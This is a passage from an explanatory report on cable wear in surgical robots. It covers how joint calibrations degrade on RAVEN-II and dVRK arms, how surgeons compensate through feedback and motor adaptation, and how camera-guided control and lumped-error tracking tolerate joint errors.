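A simulation by Joglekar and colleagues gives an idea of what happens when nobody retrains the model. They added growing errors to the joints that a surgical camera cannot see and compared several controllers. With no added error, a controller that relied on a fixed calibration left the tool a median of 0.8 mm from its goal. It left the tool 70 mm away when the added errors reached a third of what their own camera-guided controller can withstand in theory. For the roll joint, this was an error of 25 degrees, far more than gradual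 wear is likely to add. The simulation shows that a fixed calibration cannot correct new errors, but it cannot show how fast such errors arise in a real robot.

### Six hours on RAVEN-II

*Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (Peng and colleagues) measured how a calibration ages on a real robot, though over hours rather than months. The team calibrated the first three joints of a RAVEN-II's left arm: the shoulder, the elbow and the joint that slides the instrument in and out. The same joints hardly needed correction on the dVRK, but on the RAVEN-II their readings were wrong by about 2 degrees, 8 degrees and 12 mm respectively.

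For each calibration, the team mounted precise encoders directly on the joints and drove the arm along a zig-zag path for 4 to 17 minutes. A small network then learned to predict the joint errors from the robot's reported positions and motor torques, after which the team could remove the extra encoders. The whole procedure took 8 to 21 minutes. Immediately afterwards, typical errors were 0.104 degrees at the shoulder, 0.120 degrees at the elbow and 0.118 mm at the sliding joint. Using a fixed offset instead, which subtracts each joint's average error, left errors of 0.86 degrees, 1.10 degrees and 0.49 mm respectively.

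The arm then moved at random for six hours, once with nothing attached and once with a 500 g weight hanging from the tool. In a third test it stood idle. The table gives the typical error in the first and last hours.

| Joint and correction | Idle | Running, no load | Running, 500 g load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder, network | 0.124° → 0.172° | 0.142° → 0.553° | 0.114° → 0.855° |
| Shoulder, fixed offset | 0.863° → 0.879° | 0.879° → 1.000° | 0.878° → 1.174° |
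| Elbow, network | 0.211° → 0.217° | 0.232° → 0.331° | 0.251° → 0.432° |
| Elbow, fixed offset | 1.084° → 1.094° | 1.056° → 1.139° | 1.092° → 1.109° |
| Sliding joint, network | 0.113 → 0.113 mm | 0.126 → 0.165 mm | 0.122 → 0.181 mm |
| Sliding joint, fixed offset | 0.520 → 0.541 mm | 0.482 → 0.545 mm | 0.485 → 0.554 mm |

The idle robot lost almost no accuracy, so most of the loss came from use rather than the passage of time. The robot lost more accuracy when it carried a load. In the first hour, though, the loaded robot was as accurate as the unloaded one, so the extra error came from something that changed while the arm was working, not simply from the weight pulling on it.

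Peng and colleagues conclude that accuracy stays high throughout. That is fair for the elbow and the sliding joint, but it overstates the shoulder's accuracy. In the first loaded hour, the network removed 87 percent of the shoulder error left by the fixed offset. In the last hour, it removed only 27 percent. If the tool tip is 100 mm from the pivot and at right angles to the joint's axis, the shoulder error alone shifts the tip by 0.2 mm at the beginning and 1.5 mm at the end. The latter exceeds the 1 mm that Cui and colleagues allow for robotic surgery. Peng and colleagues estimate that, without the weight, the tip error ranges from 0.5 mm to 1.3 mm over the six hours, assuming that the wrist is perfectly accurate and the tool does not bend.

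How long a calibration lasts also depends on the model and its inputs. With a second-order polynomial, a curved fit with many more terms than a linear one, the shoulder error without load rose from 0.235 to 1.529 degrees, which was worse than with the crude fixed offset. When the small network used all 138 of the robot's internal readings instead of 16 selected ones, its average shoulder error over the six unloaded hours rose from 0.33 to 0.70 degrees. With only minutes of training data, a complicated model can pick up coincidences that no longer hold a few hours later.

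Six hours is about as long as a long operation, so the experiment suggests that a morning calibration would still be useful by the afternoon, though least reliable at the shoulder. The experiment cannot show whether the lost accuracy was permanent. Cables lengthened by creep would stay longer, but warm motors could cool and a temporary loss of tension could reverse overnight. Telling these causes apart would require retesting the same calibration after a rest. The team's public data set, *Data-driven calibration of RAVEN-II surgical robot with ground truth joint positions* (Peng and colleagues, 2024), lists the three six-hour tests and a set of restarts, but no recording that tests an old calibration days later.

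The six-hour trend is also not a safe guide to months of use. Miyasaka found that new cables stretch less with each pull, so the error might level off, but it might also jump when a cable starts to fray. The RAVEN-II experiment included no sterilisation or contact with tissue, and it did not cover the wrist, where the dVRK has its largest errors. The Berkeley papers measured the wrist, but not how it ages.

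Restarts are a separate problem for the elbow, where the network's error rose from 0.255 to 0.627 degrees after five of them. When the training data included one restart, the error stayed below about 0.41 degrees. A network can evidently learn to tolerate a disturbance included in its training data, but a two-minute restart is easier to include than a year of wear.

### What regular recalibration would cost

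In the doctoral dissertation *AI-Enhanced Control for Surgical Robots*, Peng concludes that each robot may need recalibrating before each operation, because its cables differ from those of other robots and change with use. Whether this is practical for a hospital depends on how long recalibration takes and how much extra wear it causes.

The shoulder of RAVEN-II gives a rough idea of how often a robot would need recalibration. Suppose the error grows steadily and the acceptable limit is half a degree, which moves a tip 100 mm away by 0.9 mm. The shoulder reaches this limit after about two and a half hours of running under the 500 g load, and after a little over four hours without load. One calibration before the operation would be enough for many procedures, but a long one under constant load would need a second calibration while the patient was on the table. Real arms pause often, so the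 actual intervals are probably longer.

Hwang and colleagues calibrated each dVRK arm separately because their cables behaved differently. At 19 minutes per arm, calibrating three instrument arms one after another would take almost an hour. Surgeons also exchange instruments during an operation, and the errors the Berkeley network corrects are mostly in the instrument. An operation that used five instruments would need about 95 minutes of calibration, not counting the time to attach and remove the spheres.

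Paradis and colleagues warn that sterilisation degrades the instrument, so a calibration made beforehand may be out of date by the time of surgery. Calibrating after sterilisation, however, requires sterile markers and a depth camera in the operating room.

For the shoulder joint of RAVEN-II, frequent short calibrations look better than rare long ones. Peng and colleagues obtained an error of 0.232 degrees from a path of three and a half minutes and 0.120 degrees from one of 17 minutes, compared with about 0.85 degrees for a fixed offset. The additional 13 minutes reduced the error by about a tenth of a degree, while six hours of unloaded running increased it by four tenths. In some of the loaded tests, however, calibrations from longer paths held their accuracy better.

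Calibration also wears the cables it is meant to correct for, because every bend over a pulley uses up some of the fatigue life that Miyasaka set out to predict. An 18-minute session adds 10 percent to the running time of an instrument that moves throughout a three-hour operation, or 30 percent if the instrument moves for only one of the three hours. Over ten uses, the sessions add three hours of motion. These estimates assume that a minute of calibration wears the cables as much as a minute of surgery, which nobody has measured. Calibration moves each joint through more of its range than surgery does, but the tool carries no load.

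For a task as simple as peg transfer, collecting training data can require more motion than the task itself. At four stops per transfer, the 1,800 training samples correspond to roughly 450 transfers, nearly twice the 240 attempts used to test the network. On a da Vinci instrument, a separate calibration session might also use up one of the ten permitted uses, worth about $250. Research robots have no such limit, but their cables break. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Peng thanks a colleague for repairing the RAVEN-II many times after its cables broke.

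## How do surgeons compensate for a worn robot?

A surgeon can use a worn robot without coloured spheres, a depth camera or 18 minutes of calibration. People can compensate for the robot's errors in two ways, only one of which involves learning about the robot.

In *feedback correction*, the surgeon sees the tool going off course during a movement and steers it back. *Adaptation* takes place between movements, so after several misses to the left, the surgeon aims further right from the start.

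A person can achieve a high success rate either by using feedback to correct errors or by adapting to the change in the machine. Researchers can tell these apart by hiding the view of the tool, as they can with a controller. They can also measure only the start of a movement, before the person has had time to react, or undo the change in the machine without warning. Once the change is undone, someone who adapted misses in the opposite direction, while someone who relied on feedback alone carries on as before. Psychologists call this miss an after-effect and treat it as a sign of learning.

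### A model of learning from misses

The standard model of adaptation calculates each correction from the previous correction and the previous miss:

*x*(*n* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*n*) + *b* × *e*(*n*)

Here *n* is the movement number, *x* is the correction the person has learned, and *e* is the miss that remains after that correction. The retention *a* is the share of the correction that carries over to the next movement. The learning rate *b* is the share of the latest miss that the person adds to the correction. If the machine shifts the tool by *f*, then *e* = *f* − *x*.

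Suppose a worn wrist puts the tool 2 mm to the left, and a surgeon has a retention of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.2. (These values are only for illustration.)

| Movement | Learned correction | Remaining miss | Kept for next time | Added from the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 mm | 2.000 mm | 0.000 mm | 0.400 mm |
| 2 | 0.400 mm | 1.600 mm | 0.380 mm | 0.320 mm |
| 3 | 0.700 mm | 1.300 mm | 0.665 mm | 0.260 mm |
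| 4 | 0.925 mm | 1.075 mm | 0.879 mm | 0.215 mm |
| 5 | 1.094 mm | 0.906 mm | 1.039 mm | 0.181 mm |

The correction grows more slowly each time and levels off at 1.6 mm. At that point, the surgeon forgets 0.08 mm of the correction between movements (5 percent of 1.6 mm) and adds 0.08 mm back (20 percent of the remaining 0.4 mm). In general, the correction levels off at *bf*/(1 − *a* + *b*). The surgeon must correct the remaining 0.4 mm using feedback.

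If a nurse now fits a new instrument that has no error, the surgeon's first movement misses by 1.6 mm to the right, and the next two miss by 1.2 and 0.9 mm.

Gradual wear is an easy case for this kind of learning. If the error grows by 0.001 mm with every movement, the surgeon's correction is only about 0.003 mm smaller than it would be for a constant error of the same size. Forgetting leaves far more of the error uncorrected than the speed of the wear.

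Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, measured retention and learning rates in 14 people. Each person moved a handle to a target 10 cm away while a robotic arm pushed the hand sideways, with a force that increased with the hand's speed. In some trials the arm instead confined the hand to a straight channel and recorded how hard the person pushed against its sides. The channel kept sideways errors below 0.6 mm, leaving almost nothing for feedback to correct, so the push reflected the force the person had learned to expect.

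People first learned to resist a force in one direction, then briefly faced the opposite force. By the end, their sideways push in the channel was close to zero or reversed, as if they had forgotten the first force. But over the next 10 to 20 channel trials, the original push came back, then slowly faded.

A single learning process cannot produce this rebound. Smith and colleagues explained it with two parallel processes that follow the same equation and add their corrections together. The fast process has a learning rate of 0.21 and a retention of 0.59, and the slow one has a learning rate of 0.02 and a retention of 0.992. After ten movements without any error, the fast process keeps less than 1 percent of its correction and the slow process keeps 92 percent. The short spell with the opposite force had cancelled the total correction without erasing the slow memory, whose effect reappeared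 once the fast one faded. *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour* (2026), a study of brain stimulation, still uses the two-process model twenty years later.

With these values, the slow process would eventually account for more than four-fifths of the correction for a lasting change. That suits cable wear, but the experiment covered a single session and cannot show how much a surgeon retains between operations. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation* (2025), people lost part of their adaptation during a one-minute pause. Random disturbances to their movements also weakened the fast process, so a joint may be harder to learn if its error varies from one movement to the next.

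### Learning without noticing

People often call a surgeon's compensation tacit, meaning that the surgeon compensates without being able to explain how. *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size* (Werner, van Aken and colleagues, 2015) used a more exact test. People moved a cursor to targets on a screen that hid their hand, and the cursor travelled at an angle to the hand's true direction. After they had adapted, the experimenters removed the cursor and asked them to reach for the targets again, in one block using what they had learned and in another not using it.

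The difference between the two blocks measures how much of the correction is under conscious control. Any correction that remains when people try not to make it is tacit. By this definition, feedback correction is not tacit knowledge of a robot, even when a surgeon does it without thinking, because no correction remains once the view is gone.

People could consciously control part of the correction, and their awareness increased as the rotation grew from 20 to 60 degrees. Their reaches shifted towards the adapted direction when they tried to use what they had learned, and shifted further if the experimenters had explained the rotation beforehand. When they tried not to use it, they moved almost as they had before the rotation, so the unconscious part of the correction cannot have been large.

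The way a change is introduced affects how much people learn tacitly. In *Adapting to visuomotor rotations in stepped increments increases implicit motor learning*, Modchalingam, Ciccone and colleagues (2023) exposed 105 people to a 60-degree visuomotor rotation. One group had the full rotation at once, another had it increase with every reach until it was complete after 60 reaches, and the third had it increase in steps, with time to adapt to each. The experimenters measured the direction of each reach at its fastest point, before feedback could change it much.

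All three groups eventually corrected for about 86 percent of the rotation. But when they tried not to use any strategy, the stepped group still reached about 22 degrees off to the side, compared with 11 to 12 degrees in the other two. As a robot wears over months, a surgeon makes many movements at almost the same error, which arguably resembles the stepped schedule more than the continuous one. Even in the stepped group, though, the tacit correction covered little more than a third of the rotation.

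A rotation of 60 degrees is also much larger than most errors in a worn wrist. *Concurrent Implicit Adaptation to Multiple Opposite Perturbations* (2023) used rotations of only 5 degrees, in opposite directions at different targets. People regained their accuracy at all the targets and showed after-effects in the matching directions. In questionnaires, they reported noticing neither the start nor the end of the change. Learning at one target had little effect on neighbouring targets. A robot's errors vary with position, so it would help a surgeon to be able to store different corrections for different places.

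Tacit learning has a drawback when the machine changes back. In *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning* (2019), people who had adapted without a strategy showed large after-effects, while people who had consciously aimed to one side did not. A surgeon who has adapted to an instrument's leftward pull without noticing will keep compensating for the first few movements after a nurse replaces it, whereas one who knew about the pull can stop immediately.

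### Nine novices, a surgical resident and a program

These experiments used handles and cursors. Hwang and colleagues made the most direct comparison on a surgical robot in the peg-transfer study that tested their second calibration method. A program moved the blocks with and without calibration, and ten people did the same task by teleoperation, watching through a stereo camera.

One of the ten, Danyal Fer, was a surgical resident and an author of the study. Fer had performed more than 900 operations and spent more than 150 hours with the surgical robot. The other nine were students and researchers who had never operated any robot in this way. They received five minutes of instruction and began without practice.

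Each block had an opening with a 4.5 mm radius and had to fit over a peg 2.25 mm wide. In the one-arm version, the same arm carried every block. In the parallel version, both arms could carry blocks at the same time. In the handover version, the standard exercise for trainee surgeons, one arm passed each block to the other. The table gives the number of successful transfers and the average time per transfer.

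| Operator | One arm | Two arms in parallel | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine novices | 610 of 636 (95.9%), 12.3 s | 626 of 642 (97.5%), 10.9 s | 599 of 632 (94.8%), 15.5 s |
| Surgical resident | 120 of 120, 4.7 s | 115 of 118 (97.5%), 4.8 s | 120 of 120, 7.9 s |
| Program, uncalibrated | 26 of 75 (34.7%), 5.6 s | 37 of 68 (54.4%), 3.6 s | 14 of 79 (17.7%), 6.3 s |
| Program, calibrated | 120 of 120, 5.2 s | 120 of 120, 3.0 s | 120 of 120, 6.0 s |

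The calibrated program in the bottom row also used software that planned faster movements. Without that software, it took up to half a second longer per transfer but still never failed. The resident was faster than the program with one arm but slower with two, where the program could more easily do two things at once.

People also had more collisions than the calibrated program. In a typical round of 12 transfers, the resident had six and the novices eight, counting contacts between the two arms and with the sides of the pegs, while the program had none. The program's times also varied far less. It finished its one-arm rounds in 62.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, compared with 56.7 seconds and a deviation of 6.0 for the resident, and 145.8 seconds and a deviation of 44.7 for the novices.

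Novices who had never used the robot had a one-arm success rate 61 percentage points above that of the uncalibrated program and only 4 points below the resident's. The resident's advantage over the program is therefore unlikely to have come mainly from a feel for the worn cables. Experience made a much greater difference to speed, since the resident needed less than half the novices' time.

All ten people could also watch the tool approach the block and change course, whereas the uncalibrated program carried out each movement open-loop. They could try again after a failure too, and Hwang and colleagues counted a recovered block as a success. Recoveries were not the main reason for the novices' high score, since their one-arm success rate would still have been 93.4 percent without them.

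The tool's recorded paths also suggest that the operators used feedback to correct their movements. The novices' paths were long and winding because they made several attempts before picking up or placing a block. The resident often went past the target peg and came back to it. Someone who had fully learned the robot's errors would need fewer such corrections, although overshooting may also come from moving fast. Hwang and colleagues write that trained surgeons compensate for the cables "by observing and reacting to robot motion", which describes feedback correction.

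Adaptation may still have contributed. The novices spent about 80 minutes with the robot, which is long enough to learn a steady error. To measure how much they learned, the experimenters would have had to hide the tool during some movements, or swap the worn arm for an accurate one and look for after-effects. Nobody operated a calibrated robot, so the results do not show how much faster people would have been without the cable errors. The study also included only one resident, which is too few to draw conclusions about surgeons in general.

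### What experience adds

Experiments with simple movements give better evidence that surgeons learn the machine. *Robot-assisted surgery* (2015), a review of what such robots can teach neuroscientists, describes two studies by Nisky and colleagues. Experienced surgeons and novices moved between points on a flat surface, sometimes with bare hands and sometimes with the controls of a clinical da Vinci Si.

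Using the controls changed people's accuracy, speed and smoothness by amounts that depended on the direction of movement, as expected if the mass and friction of the hand controls resist some movements more than others. The review suggests that people may adapt to these effects within one session of several hundred movements. In the second study, experienced surgeons were better at coordinating the joints of their arm, so that variation in one joint offset variation in another and the hand stayed on its intended path.

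*Using Artificial Intelligence for Assistance Systems* (2022), another review, reports that the novices partly learned to compensate for the robot's behaviour, and that experienced surgeons may already have had an internal model of it. Such a model would be tacit knowledge in the sense used here if it shaped a surgeon's movements from the start and the surgeon could not switch it off. But Nisky and colleagues studied the ordinary feel of the controls, such as how a da Vinci's handles resist the hand, and not surgeons' knowledge of a fault in one particular robot, such as a wrist that stops 4 degrees short.

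The newspaper account of the Berkeley robot said its human operators compensated unconsciously for the stretched cables. This is plausible, since the laboratory experiments show that people can adapt to small errors without noticing. But an operator can also steer by eye without thinking about it, and nobody has tested which the Berkeley operators were doing.

### The price of coping

A robot can remain usable while the work becomes slower and more tiring. Researchers can test how much error people can handle by adding some on purpose. In *Effects of master-slave tool misalignment in a teleoperated surgical robot*, Kim, Bargar and colleagues (2015) turned the tool or the camera view away from the direction of the user's hand during peg transfer on a RAVEN-II. Users could compensate for misalignments of up to about 20 degrees. This kind of misalignment can come from errors in the robot's kinematic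 model or from clutching, in which the surgeon briefly disconnects the controls to move the hands to a more comfortable position.

The dVRK arms in the peg-transfer study had typical errors of 9 to 15 degrees in the roll and wrist joints, with extremes of about 26 degrees. Each joint's error was therefore usually within the range that people could handle on the RAVEN-II. This helps explain why novices did so well on a robot that a program could hardly use without calibration. The comparison is rough, because errors in several joints can add up or cancel out.

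Position matters as well as angle. In *Visual–perceptual mismatch in robotic surgery* (Abiri, Tao and colleagues, 2016), 45 novices transferred pegs on a da Vinci. Those working with a 10 cm mismatch between the controls and the arms, caused by clutching, dropped significantly more pegs and took longer than those whose controls were aligned. Adding touch feedback reduced these effects in some cases.

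Backlash is a different problem because the error reverses with the direction of movement. Suppose the tool in the earlier example misses by 2 mm to the left on one movement and 2 mm to the right on the next. The surgeon learns a small correction from each miss, but it is in the wrong direction for the next movement. With the same retention and learning rate, each movement soon misses by about 2.23 mm, compared with 2 mm without learning. A surgeon would have to store a separate correction for each direction. People can do this for separate targets, but that does not prove they can do it for slack in a cable.

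Performance does suffer when backlash is large. In bench-top tests on a flexible endoscopic robot, researchers deliberately increased the backlash in the tool's bending joints, and performance on three tasks dropped clearly once it exceeded 10 degrees. That threshold is half the misalignment that RAVEN-II users could handle, though the two robots are too different for an exact comparison.

*Real-time Monocular 2D and 3D Perception of Endoluminal Scenes* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured burden. The robot sends two flexible instruments down channels attached to an endoscope, a bendable tube with a camera at its tip. When the surgeon rotates the endoscope to see another area, the instruments rotate with it, so moving the controller left no longer moves the tool left on the screen. The team's software estimates the rotation from the camera image and adjusts the controls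 so that the directions match again.

Professionals and inexperienced users steered an instrument along a curved path of ten points, with and without this correction.

| Users | Abnormal mapping | Corrected mapping | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 233 s | 66 s | 71.7% |
| Inexperienced users | 254 s | 72 s | 71.7% |

Professionals and inexperienced users could both finish the path with the abnormal mapping, but they took more than three times as long as with the normal one. Professionals were about 8 percent faster than inexperienced users with either mapping, so experience gave them no extra advantage with the abnormal one.

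Some of the saving may come from practice, since the corrected runs appear to have followed the uncorrected ones. The mapping also changed suddenly and by a lot, whereas a cable stretches over months, so the result does not mean that wear triples the length of an operation. Keyhole surgery without a robot has a similar problem when an assistant holds the camera at an angle. According to *Eye-Hand Coordination during Dynamic Visuomotor Rotations* (2009), operators then have to slow down and proceed by trial and error.

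Exchanging instruments can also slow adaptation. If one instrument pulls to the left and its replacement pulls to the right, the surgeon has to unlearn the old correction while learning the new one. Smith and colleagues show that this is slow because the long-lasting process is still biased toward the old direction. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* (2010) found that the effect lasted even longer than the two-process model predicted, which suggests that people also have slower forms of motor memory.

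### When the view arrives late

Because people depend heavily on feedback, they struggle when it fails. Researchers have studied this mostly by delaying the picture or the robot's response, as happens when surgeon and patient are far apart. Such delays weaken the ability surgeons use to compensate for wear, although delay is not itself a form of wear.

In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) added communication delays to a peg-transfer task on a robot that already had a 150-millisecond delay. The table shows how operators performed without assistance.

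| Added delay | Time | Task completion | Tool path | Workload (maximum 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 127 s | 100% | 124 cm | 8 |
| 300 ms | 148 s | 93% | 142 cm | 28 |
| 600 ms | 202 s | 68% | 188 cm | 47 |
| 900 ms | 280 s | 36% | 255 cm | 60 |

The tool's average speed fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 9.2 mm per second, so people lost time mainly because the tool travelled twice as far. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* (2024) cites earlier research that offers a possible explanation. The tool approaches its target normally when the delay is short, but swings back and forth when the delay is longer because the operator keeps correcting an error that is already out of date. The paper adds that a surgeon's skill and experience may not fully make up for this. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* (2026) suggests that surgeons may instead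 have to move more slowly near critical structures.

Delay would make a worn instrument harder for a surgeon to control, because each movement would still start in the wrong direction and the surgeon would see the mistake later. None of these experiments combined delay with a worn robot, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

People can also get worse without realising it. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) had eight students without medical training sew in a simulator with delays of up to 300 milliseconds, and analysed the results of seven. Stitching errors increased significantly as the delay rose from 0 to 100 milliseconds, but brain activity changed significantly only beyond 150 milliseconds in the left side of a region that combines sight with the sense of hand position. Ichihara and Miura conclude that the students'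 precision "unconsciously declined" at shorter delays.

That conclusion depends on inferring awareness from brain activity, and activity on the right side of the same region changed over the whole range of delays. Asking the students whether they had noticed anything would have been a more direct test. Surgeons' own ratings suggest something similar, though. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system* (2023), eight senior advisers and eight trainee surgeons operated on pigs with delays of up to 200 milliseconds. The advisers tended to give lower ratings once the delay reached 150 milliseconds, while the operators' ratings did not differ markedly.

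## Can a camera in the loop make up for a worn instrument?

Novices could use a worn dVRK because they watched the tool and steered it onto the block. Visual servoing gives a program the same ability by making repeated small corrections from camera images. The encoders can then be off by several degrees without causing a miss, as long as the image shows both tool and target clearly.

### Half a second of correction

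Paradis and colleagues used visual servoing in peg transfer only at the moments that need accuracy. A block can travel between pegs a few millimetres off course without harm, but the robot has to be precise when it grasps the block or drops it over a peg. They therefore split each pick and each placement into three phases:

1. *Approach.* The robot moves open-loop to a point above the block or peg, relying on its encoders.
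2. *Correction.* A learned policy takes over. Ten times a second, it receives a colour image from a camera above the board and outputs a small sideways movement.
3. *Completion.* Once the policy signals that the tool is in place, the robot lowers the tool and grasps the block, or opens the jaws and lets the block drop onto the peg.

To train the policy, an operator steered the tool to the right spot from random starting points up to 5 mm away. The operator did this 15 times at each of 12 pegs, for both picking and placing, for a total of 180 demonstrated transfers, all with one instrument. Each correction lasted about two seconds. Software then labelled every recorded image with the direction the operator moved next and whether the tool was already within 2 mm of its final position.

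The robot's unreliable encoders supplied the positions used to compute these labels. But each direction is the difference between two positions recorded moments apart, so an error that is nearly the same in both mostly cancels out.

Four neural networks process each image. The robot follows the average of the movements they output and stops correcting when at least three of them indicate, with confidence above 70 percent, that the tool has arrived. A pick took seven corrections on average, lasting 0.7 seconds and moving the tool 2.2 mm. A placement took five corrections, lasting 0.5 seconds and moving the tool 1.9 mm. A whole transfer took 10.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 seconds without corrections.

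### The same policy on three instruments

Paradis and colleagues then tested the robot with three needle drivers of the same type, whose cables had worn differently. They compared the visual policy, trained only on instrument A, with the Berkeley group's earlier recurrent calibration model. They fitted that model to each instrument in turn and tested each version on all three. The table gives the share of successful transfers.

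| Instrument in use | No calibration | Calibration fitted to A | Calibration fitted to B | Calibration fitted to C | Visual policy trained on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.6% | 97.5% | 48.1% | 55.2% | 99.2% |
| B | 31.3% | 58.5% | 98.3% | 67.0% | 99.2% |
| C | 47.2% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

Calibration worked almost as well as the camera when it matched the instrument in use. Its success rate fell to between 28 and 82 percent in the six mismatched pairs, and in three of them the robot did worse than with no calibration.

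An outdated correction can make the error worse. Suppose a joint on instrument A stops 4 degrees short, so the calibration adds 4 degrees to every command. On another instrument whose joint stops 1 degree short, the same correction causes an overshoot of 3 degrees. For a constant error in a single joint, an old correction helps only if the present error is in the same direction and more than half as large as the original.

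If a cable keeps stretching as an instrument ages and pushes the joint further in the same direction, an old calibration becomes less accurate but is still better than none. Swapping the instrument, repairing it or retensioning a cable can instead shrink or reverse the error. The mismatched results in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a calibration fails on an instrument that stays on the robot.

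The visual policy's results apply more easily to gradual wear, because the policy stores nothing about the instrument, so it doesn't matter whether the error developed overnight or over a year. Its success depends on how large the miss is and how the tool responds to small commands. For picks, the average correction was 1.7 mm on instrument A, 2.5 mm on B and 2.2 mm on C, all well within the 5 mm covered by the demonstrations. Nobody has tested the policy on an instrument so worn that the approach ends more than 5 mm from the target. The policy also corrected only sideways position, at a fixed height, and could not correct a jaw at the wrong angle.

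This is feedback correction without learning, so even after a thousand picks with instrument B the robot would still arrive about 2.5 mm off.

### Why inexact corrections are enough

The visual policy sends its corrections through the same worn cables that caused the miss, so the corrections are inexact too. Repetition makes up for this. If each correction removes a share *k* of the remaining miss *e*, then

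*e*(*n* + 1) = (1 − *k*) × *e*(*n*).

Suppose the tool is 3 mm from its target and the program commands a 3 mm movement, but worn cables deliver only 70 percent of it. Then *k* is 0.7, and the miss falls below 0.1 mm in three steps. The table compares this with two machines that move too far. A minus sign means the tool has passed the target.

| Correction | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
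| Start | 3.00 mm | 3.00 mm | 3.00 mm |
| 1 | 0.90 mm | −1.50 mm | −3.60 mm |
| 2 | 0.27 mm | 0.75 mm | 4.32 mm |
| 3 | 0.08 mm | −0.38 mm | −5.18 mm |

The miss shrinks for any *k* between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the previous miss, so the tool swings wider each time. Below 0, the tool moves away from the target. This loop would diverge only if cable wear more than doubled the robot's response or reversed it.

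The tool can also move at an angle *φ* to the intended direction, in which case the miss shrinks only when *k* is less than 2 cos *φ*. At 15 degrees the limit is 1.93, barely below the limit of 2 for a tool that moves in exactly the intended direction. At 75 degrees it is 0.52, and at 90 degrees no correction brings the tool closer. Small steps are therefore safer when the direction is uncertain. The policy of Paradis and colleagues moved the tool only about 0.3 mm per update during picks.

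Slack in a cable delays the correction. When a joint reverses, the first command may only take up the slack, without moving the tool. The next image shows the tool still off target by the same amount, so the robot sends another command and the tool moves. At ten updates a second, the delay is perhaps a tenth of a second. An open-loop movement, which has no such feedback, would end in the wrong place.

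### Errors that the camera cannot separate

The peg-transfer policy mapped images directly to movements without calculating the arm's position. Many other programs need to estimate where the tool is relative to the camera, for example to move the jaws to a point on a thread that software has located in three dimensions. Errors in the joint readings, or in the calibration that places the robot's base relative to the camera, can make this estimate wrong.

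*Robotic Tool Tracking under Partially Visible Kinematic Chain* (Richter, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proves that images alone cannot separate errors in the joint readings from errors in the camera calibration when part of the arm is out of view. Suppose the tip of a tool, 100 mm beyond the pivot, appears 1.7 mm too far to the left. The pivot joint may be 1 degree away from its reading, the camera calibration may be rotated by 1 degree about the pivot, or each may contribute half a degree. All three cases produce the same image. The proof covers any number of hidden joints. Any share of each joint's error can be attributed to the camera calibration instead, so infinitely many combinations of errors fit the same image.

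The proof makes no assumption about how the errors behave over time. If they stayed constant, moving the arm through many positions could reveal some of them, as a calibration session does, but hysteresis keeps changing them during an operation.

Richter and colleagues therefore estimate only the combined effect, which they call the *lumped error*. It consists of six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, and has the same effect as slightly turning and shifting the robot's base. A dVRK arm has six joints besides the gripper, four of them hidden. Lumping reduces the unknowns from twelve to eight, or to six if the software ignores errors in the short, visible wrist.

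The software tracks the lumped error by keeping a large set of guesses. For each guess, it calculates where the tool's markers and shaft edges should appear in the next image. It gives more weight to guesses that match the image and replaces poor ones with slightly altered copies of good ones. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a dVRK with a fixed camera calibration could not grasp pieces of chicken, but it grasped them repeatedly when the software tracked the tool this way.

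However, the lumped error is a poor measure of wear. It changes if a cable stretches, but also if somebody bumps the camera. It also changes as the arm moves, even if every joint error stays the same, because the same angular error shifts the tool differently in different arm positions. So if the tool leaves the camera's view, the last estimate goes out of date once the arm moves far.

### How much joint error the loop can withstand

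Tracking the lumped error locates the visible part of the tool, but the robot's values for the hidden joint angles remain wrong. The controller uses those values to convert a desired tool movement into motor commands, so the tool starts moving in a slightly wrong direction. Joglekar and colleagues calculated how wrong the angles can be before repeated correction fails.

Joglekar and colleagues used Lyapunov analysis, a standard technique that tracks a quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. They chose half the squared error in the tool's position and roll. If the controller always makes that quantity fall, the tool must end up at the goal. An error in the roll reading rotates the tool's sideways movement by the same angle. If the pitch reading is correct, any roll error below 90 degrees leaves some movement towards the goal, as the cosine rule above suggests. A wrong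 pitch reading also stretches the movement more in one direction than in the other. Allowing for this within the dVRK's joint limits, they obtained a bound of 75 degrees on the roll error, far above the typical error of 10 degrees. The readings for the other three hidden joints can be wrong by any amount that the joints' mechanical limits allow.

The proof also assumes that the first joint adds little to the tool's roll and that the joint errors hardly change while the controller is working. The first assumption is usually true, and the roll joint can easily correct any roll the first joint adds. The second holds for creep, since a cable that stretches over weeks barely changes length during a movement of a few seconds, but not for backlash, because the error jumps whenever a joint reverses. Joglekar and colleagues did not include changing errors in the analysis, but argued from their hardware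 tests that the changes are small enough to ignore. The proof also treats corrections as continuous and immediate, and depends on accurate tracking of the visible tool.

They then simulated 50 movements at each of 51 levels of error, controlling only the four hidden joints. The errors in pitch and insertion grew along with the roll error, reaching 53 degrees and 184 mm at the highest level. The table shows median position errors, and its last column gives the error while the tool followed a moving goal.

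| Roll error | Fixed calibration, final miss | Camera-guided, final miss | Camera-guided, error on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8 mm | 0.6 mm | 14.9 mm |
| about 30° | 70.3 mm | 0.8 mm | 13.8 mm |
| about 60° | 127.5 mm | 0.8 mm | 11.5 mm |
| 75° | 146.9 mm | 1.0 mm | 24.3 mm |
| 90° | 156.2 mm | 72.1 mm | 59.0 mm |

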